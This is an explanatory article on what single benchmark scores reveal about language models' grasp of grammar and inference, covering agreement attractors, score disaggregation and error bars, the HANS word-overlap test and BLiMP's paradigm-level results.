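# What a single benchmark score shows about a language model's grasp of a linguistic phenomenon

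## What a benchmark score measures, and three ways to earn it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare language models. Many benchmarks test a linguistic phenomenon, which is a regularity of grammar or meaning, such as the agreement between an English subject and its verb ("the key is", "the keys are"). The result is usually a single score, the overall accuracy, which is the share of items the model answers correctly. This score alone does not prove whether the model has learned the phenomenon. A model can score high without knowing the rule being tested, or know the rule and score low for unrelated reasons. Researchers have therefore investigated further by breaking down the score, changing the words in the items, searching the training text for the items, or asking the question in another way.

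### From word probabilities to right and wrong answers

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes how training produces these probabilities. At the start the model's predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the output with the word that actually follows in the text and adjusts the model's internal parameters, so that the error would be smaller if the same context came up again. Over a vast amount of text these corrections add up. Nobody supplies a rule of grammar along the way. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of them: GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics".)

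The probability of a whole sentence follows from the probabilities of its words. One multiplies the probability of the first word by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. A product of many small numbers soon becomes unmanageably small, so researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(word N | words 1 to N−1)

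On its own, this number is a poor guide to grammar. Long sentences, rare words and unlikely messages all lower it. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". They attribute this to people writing about one moon far more often than about several.

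The standard solution is to use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not. The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) illustrates the method with "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The two sentences have the same length and nearly the same words, and the reader can tell what the faulty one was meant to convey, so a difference in probability should come mostly from the grammar. This control is weaker when the sentences are poorly matched. Hu and colleagues point out that a model might well give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" simply because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about a Cordelia, which would not be evidence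 that the model has trouble with reflexive pronouns.

Each item is scored as either right or wrong, however small the difference in probability. If a model gives "are" a probability of 0.03 after "The keys to the cabinet" and "is" a probability of 0.01, the item counts as correct. It would also count as correct if the probabilities were 0.0101 and 0.01. Random guessing would score about 50%.

### Three explanations of a high score

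Suppose a model picks the right verb in 95% of such pairs. One explanation is that it has learned an abstract principle about sentence structure, that the verb agrees with the head noun of its subject, whatever that noun is and wherever it appears. Such a model should do about as well on new items as on old ones. Its accuracy should hold when other nouns come between subject and verb, and when the nouns are rare or invented, as long as the text shows whether they are singular or plural.

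Another explanation is a surface heuristic, a shortcut based on visible features. The obvious one here is to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. This gives the right verb in "the keys are" but the wrong one in "the keys to the cabinet are", where the nearest noun is singular. Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. A model that used only this heuristic would do well on new sentences without attractors, even those with unusual words. But it would get every sentence wrong when the nearest noun was an attractor, which is much worse than guessing, so its pattern of errors would be recognisable.

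A model may also score well through familiarity, because the test items resemble its training text. It may have seen "dogs bark" so often that it can judge the pair without a rule, or it may have seen the test item itself. If so, its accuracy should fall towards 50% as new items become less similar to the training text.

Real models can combine all of these. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes benchmark scores in general as a mixture of memorised material, generalisation within the range of the training data and a varying reliance on surface patterns. An experiment on agreement shows this mixture in practice. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) borrowed a method that psychologists have used with children since the 1950s, in which they teach a made-up noun and then see how the learner uses it. They tested two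 versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text. They added two new words to its vocabulary, a singular and a plural, and trained only the strings of numbers that stand for those words, on 30 examples in all. In one version of the experiment, the examples were pictures of one or several imaginary creatures. The captions were identical apart from the new noun, so the neighbouring words didn't show whether it was singular or plural.

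The test used 2,800 minimal pairs with zero to three attractors. Both models chose the right verb more often than chance at every number of attractors, whether they had learned the nouns from pictures or from sentences. The test contained no familiar pairings of noun and verb, so such pairings cannot explain this result. But accuracy was lower than for real nouns, and it fell as the number of attractors rose. Some of the gap may be due to how little training the models had on the new nouns. The decline with attractors is harder to reconcile with a rule that the models apply everywhere, and it suggests that they also relied on something more superficial.

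### Competence and performance

These explanations rest on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is what a speaker knows about the language, and performance, which is what the speaker does with it on a given occasion, subject to tiredness, distraction and the limits of memory. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it applies to machines without assuming that they know things as people do. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A benchmark records performance, so researchers have to infer competence.

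The inference can fail in both directions. A student who cheats can pass without knowing the material, and a nervous student who knows it may fail. Millière and Rathkopf's machine counterpart of the cheat is a program that answers addition problems from a giant table of stored sums. It answers every problem in the table correctly but can't answer any others, so they say it lacks competence at addition. A network that had learned a general procedure would have that competence, even if the procedure was nothing like the one people learn at school.

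A model can also score below its ability. In one comparison that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people outperformed language models at agreement in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people, however, had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples before each item, a language model did as well as the people or better, although the model itself had not changed between the two tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the format of the prompt, the division of text into tokens and restrictions on the form of the answer can also lower a score.

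The danger of this defence is that an appeal to hidden competence could excuse any failure. Lampinen's case is persuasive because the excuse was testable. If a lack of orientation caused the errors, then providing orientation should remove them, and it did.

### What the average conceals

Most benchmarks contain items of several kinds. A group of items that share a controlled property, such as having an attractor, is a condition. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the conditions, each weighted by its share of the items:

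overall accuracy = (share of condition 1 × accuracy in condition 1) + (share of condition 2 × accuracy in condition 2) + …

Suppose a test has 1,000 agreement items, 900 without an attractor and 100 with one. A model that always agrees with the nearest noun gets all of the 900 right and all of the 100 wrong, so it scores 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. A model that has learned the rule but errs on 5% of each kind of item scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 95% = 95%. The scores differ by five points, although only the second model has learned the rule.

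| How the model answers | No attractor (900 items) | Attractor (100 items) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the nearest noun | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Follows the rule, with 5% slips | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Remembers 900 items, guesses on 100 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The five-point lead depends on the mix of items. If only 10 of the 1,000 items had an attractor, the nearest-noun model would score 99% and beat the model with the rule. If half of them did, it would score 50%. Even with the original mix, a model that scores 90% overall could have any accuracy from 0% to 100% on the attractor items, because its accuracy on the other items would only have to range from 100% down to about 89% to compensate.

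The bottom row of the table shows that splitting scores by attractor can reveal the nearest-noun heuristic but not memorization. Suppose a model saw 900 of the 1,000 items in training, spread evenly over both conditions, and answers those from memory but guesses at random on the other 100. It gets about 95% in each condition, like the model with the rule. Detecting memorization would require separating the items the model saw in training from those it didn't, which takes either access to the training data or newly written items.

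The weights in the average reflect either someone's choice or where the items happened to come from. Graichen and colleagues, who reviewed 337 articles on the grammatical abilities of language models, criticize BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical contrasts, for combining dissimilar cases into equally weighted composite scores, which may obscure differences in difficulty and relevance.

### The agreement test of 2016

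The arithmetic above is close to what happened in an influential early study. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested whether a network with no built-in representation of sentence structure could learn a regularity that depends on it. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sentence word by word and carries a running record forward. The Transformer has since replaced this design in nearly all language models. They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off just before a present-tense verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet", and trained the network to predict whether the verb was singular or plural. They used 9% of the sentences for training and reserved 90% for testing, so that the test set would include enough examples of even rare constructions.

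The network was wrong on only 0.83% of the test items, but that doesn't by itself show near-complete mastery, because about 95% of the items required very little grammar. Linzen and his co-authors also trained a network that saw only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, without the prepositions, verbs and other words that signal structure, and it was wrong on just 4.2%. In most sentences the subject is close to its verb and nothing misleading comes between them.

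The error rate varied with the nouns between the subject and the verb. When the last intervening noun had the same number as the subject, the error rate was 0.7% for singular subjects and 1.4% for plural ones. When it had the opposite number, making it an attractor, the rates were 6.5% and 5.4%. With four attractors in a row, the network was wrong on 17.6% of items.

The 17.6% error rate is about twenty times the overall rate, but it is far below the 100% that the nearest-noun heuristic would produce on those items and the 84% that the noun-only approach reached, so the network must have picked up a good deal of structure. It seems to have depended heavily on small grammatical words. With one attractor and no relative clause, it got 3.2% of answers wrong. The error rate was 9.9% with a relative clause that began with a word like "that", and 25% when the writer had left that word out ("The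 landmarks this article lists here are…").

Linzen and colleagues had trained that network on the question they were asking. They also tested a language model trained only to predict the next word, and counted it correct if it gave the right verb form the higher probability, for example P(are) > P(is) after "The keys to the cabinet". Its overall error rate was 6.78%, an accuracy above 93%, but it did worse than chance on the hardest items. The attractors were therefore pushing it toward the wrong form. A much larger language model from Google was wrong on 28.5% of a sample of sentences with one attractor. The researchers concluded that training on next-word prediction alone was not enough for a network of this type to learn the dependency.

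Later results contradicted that conclusion. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) used the same test and found that LSTM language models do learn the dependency if they have enough capacity. Goldberg, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, then tested BERT, a Transformer from Google, and reported in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019) that it was 96% to 97% correct whether a sentence had one, two, three or four attractors. The comparison is not exact, because BERT also sees the words after the verb and Goldberg had to drop some of the sentences. Still, it is striking that accuracy stayed flat as attractors were added. The 2016 split correctly identified a weakness in particular models, but the conclusion drawn from it about what next-word prediction can teach was too broad.

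Splitting a score by condition can also reveal heuristics that come and go during training. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested small language models at many points in training on the choice between "is" and "are". At first the models almost always gave "is" the higher probability because it is the more frequent word, so they were right on nearly all singular subjects and wrong on nearly all plural ones. Accuracy then rose sharply for plural subjects, except those followed by a singular attractor, and fell for singular subjects followed by a plural one, which is the pattern expected if the models made the verb agree with the nearest noun. After that, every condition improved. The average over all conditions showed little more than a flat start and then a climb, which hid the progression from word frequency to nearest noun to something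 more general. Michaelov and Arnett call the study exploratory, and it covers only one English construction.

### The limits of splitting

Every split leaves fewer items in each group, and small groups are noisy. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of that share, a measure of how far it would typically stray if one drew other items of the same kind, is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

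*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. For a score of 80% on 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points. On 50 items it is about 6, and the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from roughly 69% to 91%. Comparisons between scores are noisier. If two conditions of 50 items each both have a true accuracy of 80%, their scores can easily differ by 8 points by chance.

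In Goldberg's paper, for example, the smaller version of BERT was tested on nonsense sentences, made by replacing the original words with random ones of the same grammatical type. It scored 84% with no attractor, 81% with one and 89% with two. The last score is eight correct answers out of nine, which is too few items to show that a second attractor helps.

Even the formula can understate the error, because it assumes that the items are independent, and many are not. Miller found that the standard error for DROP, a reading benchmark that asks several questions about each passage, was three times larger once he allowed for the grouping. Sentence pairs from a single template may have the same problem, since a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) also show, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, that the usual error bars are much too narrow when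 there are fewer than a few hundred items. For example, the formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets 50 out of 50 right.

Anyone who splits a benchmark in enough ways, such as by sentence length, word frequency, topic or tense, will eventually find a group in which the model does badly, even if only by chance. With 20 unrelated splits, each with a 5% probability of showing a "significant" difference by luck, the probability that at least one does is 64%. Linzen and his co-authors, however, had a reason to look at their split before anyone saw the results, because psychologists had known for decades that attractors cause errors in people.

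Where no such reason exists, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose two checks. The auditor first shuffles the labels that say which items have the property in question, so that any remaining difference is due to chance, and keeps only the differences found with the real labels that stand out from the shuffled ones. These differences must then reappear, in the same direction and at a minimum size, on items set aside beforehand. In a test of 160 questions about linked tables, one difference passed easily. The model was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the rest. None of the 48 candidate properties passed on samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks.

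That second result is weaker than it sounds. When Repantis and colleagues simulated data of the same size with a real difference of 10 percentage points, their procedure confirmed the difference in fewer than 4% of runs. The difference had to be at least 36 points for the procedure to confirm it in 80% of runs.

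## Entailment judgements: the HANS test of word-overlap shortcuts

A split is easiest to interpret when researchers design the groups in advance so that a suspected shortcut gives the right answer in one group and the wrong answer in another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) presents a test set built this way, which concerns meaning rather than agreement. On this test set, several models with good benchmark scores behaved almost exactly as if they were only checking whether two sentences contained the same words.

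### Natural language inference and MNLI

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". The other possible answers are contradiction, if the premise makes the hypothesis false, and neutral, if the hypothesis could still be true or false.

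For years the most popular benchmark for this task was MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a crowdsourced collection of sentence pairs from ten genres of English. Researchers train a model on its 392,702 training pairs and then test it on other pairs collected in the same way. Guessing would get about 33% right, and BERT, the Google model that did well on agreement, gets 84%. But because the two sets were collected in the same way, a shortcut that works on the training pairs will probably work on the test pairs too, so you can't tell from the score whether the model relies on one.

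### Why a model might learn to match words

McCoy and his co-authors suspected three shortcuts, which they called the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics. A constituent is a group of words that forms a unit in sentence structure, such as a clause. The arrows in the table run from premise to hypothesis.

| Heuristic | The premise supposedly entails… | Gives the right answer | Gives the wrong answer |
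|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| Subsequence | any unbroken string of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | any complete constituent in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

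The heuristics are nested, because every constituent of the premise is also an unbroken string of words, and every such string consists of words from the premise. To see what a model would learn from MNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted, for each heuristic, the matching training pairs where "entailment" was the right answer and those where it wasn't.

| Heuristic | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
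|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

A model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis is therefore right on 89% of such pairs. For the two narrower heuristics, the figure is about 95%. Only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs are exceptions, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of training accuracy.

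Even those 261 pairs may not teach a model to stop relying on word overlap. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly by learning another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears.

### The design of HANS and its results

The counts show that the shortcut would work on the training data, but not that any model uses it. To test whether models do, the researchers needed many pairs on which the shortcut fails, so they created HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). The name recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it.

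HANS has 30 templates, ten for each heuristic, and 1,000 pairs from each template. The answer is "entailment" for half the templates, where the shortcut works, and "non-entailment" for the other half, where it fails. HANS counts both contradiction and neutral as "non-entailment" because the difference between them was often unclear. One template consists of a noun phrase, a preposition, another noun phrase and a verb, and produces pairs like "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

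The researchers tried to remove other reasons for failure. They chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences even when the subject and object are swapped, so a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each relevant sentence pattern in the MNLI training set.

They then tested four models trained on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order. ESIM reads sentences in sequence with an LSTM, SPINN receives a diagram of each sentence's grammatical structure, and BERT was the only one that had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. In the table, the three figures in a cell are for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs, in that order, and the overall figure is the average of all six.

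| Model | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, shortcut wrong | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99%, 100%, 97% | 1%, 2%, 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98%, 100%, 99% | 1%, 2%, 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96%, 96%, 93% | 2%, 6%, 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95%, 99%, 98% | 16%, 4%, 16% | 55% |

The models were right almost every time the shortcut worked and wrong almost every time it failed, so their answers were highly systematic. The overall scores alone could make it seem that the models were guessing, because they are close to the chance level of 50%, but guessing would have given about 50% in every column. The models were also not answering "entailment" to everything, because that would have given them about 33% on MNLI.

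Difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models' errors are concentrated on pairs where the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to people, and three linguists averaged 97%, while online workers averaged 76%. Another study had found that the same population of workers averaged 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers were about equally accurate when the answer was "entailment" (75%) and when it wasn't (77%).

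### What BERT did on particular templates

BERT's 16% on lexical overlap pairs is an average over five templates. The model was right on 39% of the pairs with a conjunction, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", and on 0% of the pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

The 39% on conjunction pairs that were not entailments is weak evidence that BERT partly understood conjunctions, because much of that score came from predicting "entailment" less often when a conjunction was present. When a conjunction pair was a real entailment, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" and "The secretaries saw the actors", BERT got 77%, well below its usual score for entailments. It therefore answered "entailment" to 77% of the conjunction pairs where that was right and to 61%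 of those where it was wrong.

Conditional sentences give a clearer sign of knowledge. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" doesn't entail that the doctor resigned, and BERT was right about this kind of clause 49% of the time. It was also right on every pair in the matching template, where the clause follows a word like "because" and is entailed, so it distinguished to some extent between "if" and "because". But the conditional sentence doesn't entail that the lawyer danced either, and BERT scored 0% on that kind of clause, so whatever it had learned about "if" applied only to the clause that follows the word.

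### Retraining with counterexamples

If the shortcut came from a lack of counterexamples, adding some to the training data should remove it. The researchers retrained each model on MNLI plus 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, none of them identical to a test pair. BERT then scored 100% in all six conditions, ESIM scored at least 99%, and SPINN's lowest score was 90%. DA reached only 26% on the lexical overlap pairs where the shortcut fails. More data could not have fixed this completely, because DA has no access to word order and so cannot distinguish "The judge called the lawyer" from "The lawyer called the judge".

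These scores have the same weakness as the original MNLI scores, since the models could have memorised the answer for each template. So McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments per model, each time leaving six of the 30 templates out of the added data and testing on those six.

The results for BERT were mixed. When the added data contained no sentences that opened with an adverb, accuracy still rose from 8% to 84% on sentences like "Probably the artists saw the authors", which doesn't entail that the artists saw the authors. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 96% on sentences like "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager", which does entail that the lawyers advised the manager. This is good evidence that BERT learned more than the templates, because the two kinds of sentence look alike but need opposite answers. Presumably BERT already encoded some information about the adverbs, and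 the added data trained it to use that information.

On other templates BERT only exchanged one shortcut for another. When the researchers left both "unless" and "because" clauses out of the added data, the retrained model got 100% of the "unless" pairs right but rejected nearly all the "because" pairs. Its accuracy on those fell from 100% to 3%, so the average was again close to 50%. With passives, BERT gave whichever answer the remaining passives in the added data had. If those were all entailments, it got 0% on the non-entailments, and vice versa.

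A different set of sentences tested whether retraining also helped outside HANS. These were comparisons with the two sides reversed, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Where the original sentence did not entail the reversed one, retraining raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

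### Architecture or training data

DA plainly failed on word order because of its architecture. Most of the evidence suggests that BERT failed because of its training data. Goldberg's agreement tests had shown that BERT could tell a verb's subject from other nearby nouns, which is the kind of information it needed for the subject-object swaps. As McCoy and colleagues argue, training on MNLI probably never taught BERT that this information was relevant to inference. The success of retraining supports their explanation, since the architecture did not change.

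*Right for the Wrong Reasons* also attributes SPINN's results partly to its architecture, because SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on constituent pairs after training on the same data. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because SPINN barely distinguished the pairs where "entailment" was correct from those where it was not. It answered "entailment" to 93% of the former and 89% of the latter.

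HANS scores also depend on how long a model trains. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, repeated the BERT experiment with the usual three passes through the MNLI data, but note that training for more than ten passes improves HANS scores significantly. Counterexamples are rare in MNLI, but a model can apparently learn from them if it sees them often enough.

### Later models

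The original result still holds for models of that kind. When Min and colleagues repeated the test, BERT scored 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS, and it labelled 94.7% of the HANS pairs "entailment". Since half the pairs are entailments, these figures imply an accuracy of about 97% where the shortcut works and 7% where it fails. *UNMASK* (2026), which develops a method for finding such shortcuts automatically, reports 9.5% for ordinarily trained BERT on the lexical overlap pairs where the shortcut fails. Training designed to counteract the shortcuts the method found raised this to 54% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point.

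Other small models have similar scores, although only their averages are published. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, trained small models to imitate larger ones. The small models scored about 82% on MNLI but 52% on HANS. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 1B, which was prompted rather than trained on MNLI, scored 52.3% on HANS. Without separate scores for entailed and non-entailed examples, we can't tell whether Gemma was following the shortcut or guessing.

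Larger models can still pick up the shortcut from MNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on just 1,000 MNLI pairs. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B then scored 92% on MNLI, 99.9% on the HANS pairs where the shortcut works and 39.2% on those where it fails. (The MNLI score is not directly comparable with BERT's 84%, because this version of the task had only two answers.) Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.2% and 45.1% on the same two sets of HANS pairs. Both models did far better than BERT on the pairs where the shortcut fails, but still scored more than 50 points lower on them than on the pairs where it works. Putting an explicit warning against the shortcut before every training example hardly changed this gap. A training method that also penalised the model for following the opposite advice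 raised the scores on the harder pairs to 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen.

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed results for prompted models. With no examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4 did no worse on lexical-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails (100%) than on those where it works (96.7%). On subsequence pairs, its score fell from 95.8% where the shortcut works to 73.5% where it fails, and on constituent pairs it fell from 96.7% to 80.0%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step almost closed the gap on constituents (96.0% and 94.0%) but widened it on subsequences (98.0% and 61.3%). People also have trouble with some of the subsequence sentences, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", so confusing wording may explain part of that gap.

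The prompt made a large difference to weaker models. On the lexical overlap pairs where the shortcut fails, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 70B fell from 40.7% to 3.6% when Yuan and colleagues added three MNLI examples to a prompt that had none. Its accuracy where the shortcut works rose from 66.9% to 100%. With the same kind of prompt, a smaller model, ChatGLM3-6B, got 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails, for all three heuristics. It may have been answering "entailment" every time, since its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs was 35.6%, about what that would produce. Llama 2 scored 57.8% on those pairs, so it was not giving one answer to everything. HANS scores split this way therefore need to be reported with a score on ordinary inference pairs.

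Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and found 91% accuracy on MNLI and 82% on HANS. They don't report separate HANS scores for examples where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer and examples where it fails. If GPT-4o was perfect on the first group, it was right on 64% of the second, and if it did equally well on both, there was no gap. Results for newer flagship models are scarce because researchers have moved away from these benchmarks. *Lost in Inference* (2024) observes that, apart from the GPT-3 paper, none of the papers announcing large language models reported a natural language inference benchmark. The gap persists in mid-sized models trained on MNLI and had become much smaller in GPT-4, but these results don't settle whether the best models of 2026 still show any gap.

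Newer tests use other materials to detect shortcuts. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) uses inference items built on phrasal constructions. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models with questions about sentences with nested clauses, some describing plausible events and others implausible ones. At the sixth level of complexity, Anthropic's Claude answered 18.0% of the hard questions correctly for plausible sentences and 15.6% for implausible ones. When it could reason before answering, it reached 58.8% and 60.8%. On easy questions at that level, reasoning added 48.9 points for implausible sentences but only 13.7 for plausible ones, which suggests that without reasoning the model had relied on what usually happens in the world.

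### Predicting the answers from word sequences

HANS tests for shortcuts that its creators had already thought of. Another approach is to check whether superficial features of a benchmark give away the answers. Earlier researchers had shown that a model could do far better than chance on inference benchmarks after reading only the hypothesis, which should be impossible if the answer depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

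Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, extended this to 19 newer multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects from moral judgement to legal questions and spatial inference. For each benchmark they trained simple classifiers on some of the items and tested them on others. The classifiers saw little more than which single words and pairs of adjacent words appeared in a question, or measures such as its readability. They had no means of reasoning about law or space. (A baseline too simple to know any grammar serves the same purpose for minimal pairs like those in BLiMP.)

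The benchmarks offer between two and seven possible answers, so raw accuracies are not comparable. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a classifier gets from chance towards perfection:

κ = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means the classifier did no better than guessing, and 1 means it was perfect. With two equally common answers, an accuracy of 80% gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. The best classifier's kappa exceeded 0.2, the researchers' threshold for detectable agreement, on nine of the 19 benchmarks. On two of them, a test about corporate lobbying and a spatial inference test called SpaceNLI, kappa was consistently above 0.6.

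This proves that the cues exist, but the classifiers had trained on items from the same benchmark, and a language model may never have had the chance to learn those cues. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested whether models use them by collecting the answers of 44 language models from 11 families. They split the test items by whether the classifier had predicted them correctly, then checked whether the language models did better on the predictable ones.

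Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on those items. The researchers call this moderate evidence. After correction for testing 11 families, the p-values were about 0.06 for OpenAI and Meta and 0.09 for the other two, so none met the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence was weaker for Anthropic and Aleph Alpha, and there was little or none for the other five families, but most of those had only two models, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

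As the researchers acknowledge, the difference might also arise because the predictable items are easier, in which case a model with the intended ability would do better on them too. HANS avoids this ambiguity because its creators wrote pairs on which the shortcut and the correct rule give opposite answers. To do the same here, someone would have to rewrite the benchmark items so that the telltale words pointed to the wrong answer.

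## BLiMP: one overall score for 67 grammatical contrasts

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, covers much more of English grammar than HANS, which tests one kind of judgement with 30 templates. Many papers report only a model's average score on BLiMP. That average can be above 80% even if the model does no better than guessing on some contrasts. On other contrasts, very simple word patterns are enough for a high score.

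### The design of BLiMP

Earlier studies each tested a few grammatical phenomena with their own measures, which made the results hard to combine. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, applied one method to many phenomena. They wrote templates that fix the order of phrases in an acceptable sentence and its unacceptable partner. A program then filled in the templates from a list of more than 3,000 words. The list records properties of each word, such as whether a noun is plural, so that the intended fault should be the only one in each pair. Each contrast, or paradigm, has 1,000 pairs.

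The 67 paradigms fall into 12 phenomena. Eight paradigms test agreement between determiners and nouns ("that chair", not "that chairs"), but only two test whether a reflexive pronoun matches the person it refers to ("Katherine can't help herself", not "himself"). Since all paradigms are the same size, they carry equal weight in the overall accuracy, so determiner-noun agreement counts four times as much as reflexive agreement. A model that guesses on one paradigm instead of getting every item right loses only 0.75 points overall.

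Warstadt and colleagues intended the overall score to summarize a model's general sensitivity to grammatical contrasts, and the breakdown by phenomenon to support more concrete conclusions about which features of grammar a model has acquired. They warned against taking a high score on a phenomenon as proof of human-like knowledge, and advised looking at several paradigms before drawing conclusions about any one grammatical concept.

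### Human and model scores

To check the answer key, about 20 people judged five pairs from each paradigm on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The majority agreed with the key on 96.4% of the pairs. Individual raters agreed with it 88.6% of the time, and Warstadt and colleagues used this figure as their human baseline. The baseline is modest because it includes careless errors. Someone with no gap in their grammar who misreads one pair in ten will score about 90%. A majority vote removes most of these errors.

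All the 2019 models fell short of the baseline. GPT-2 scored 81.5% and an LSTM 69.8%. A 5-gram model, which estimates each word's probability from the four words before it by counting sequences in a large body of text, scored 61.2%.

Graichen and colleagues collected later BLiMP results from 25 papers. The best model reached or passed the human baseline in 7 of the 11 categories they count (BLiMP has 12). But this compares the best of many models with an average rater, and the average score across models was only 72%. The median score was above 85% in every agreement category and below 75% in six others, including argument structure, quantifiers and binding, which concerns what a reflexive pronoun can refer to.

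Only eight of the 368 category scores in the review were at or below the 50% chance level. But a category score above chance can still hide failures on individual paradigms, because it is an average. GPT-2's 80.1% on binding, for example, came from seven paradigms with scores from 37% to 100%. Fourteen of the 25 papers reported no category scores, so their readers can't see even these averages.

### Four weak paradigms

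*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Renduchintala and Bhatia, 2026) reports overall scores alongside scores on four paradigms on which models tend to do badly. The table shows some of these results, along with the 2019 figures for the 5-gram model, the original GPT-2 and individual people.

| | Overall | only_npi_scope | principle_A_reconstruction | existential_there_quantifiers_2 | sentential_subject_island |
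|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | 61.2 | 30 | 40 | 62 | 61 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 81.5 | 85 | 37 | 24 | 35 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 81.51 | 63.2 | 53.6 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 83.39 | 61.3 | 55 | 62.3 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 84.16 | 63.8 | 49.6 | 57.6 | 49.9 |
| Individual people | 88.6 | 72 | 78 | 76 | 61 |

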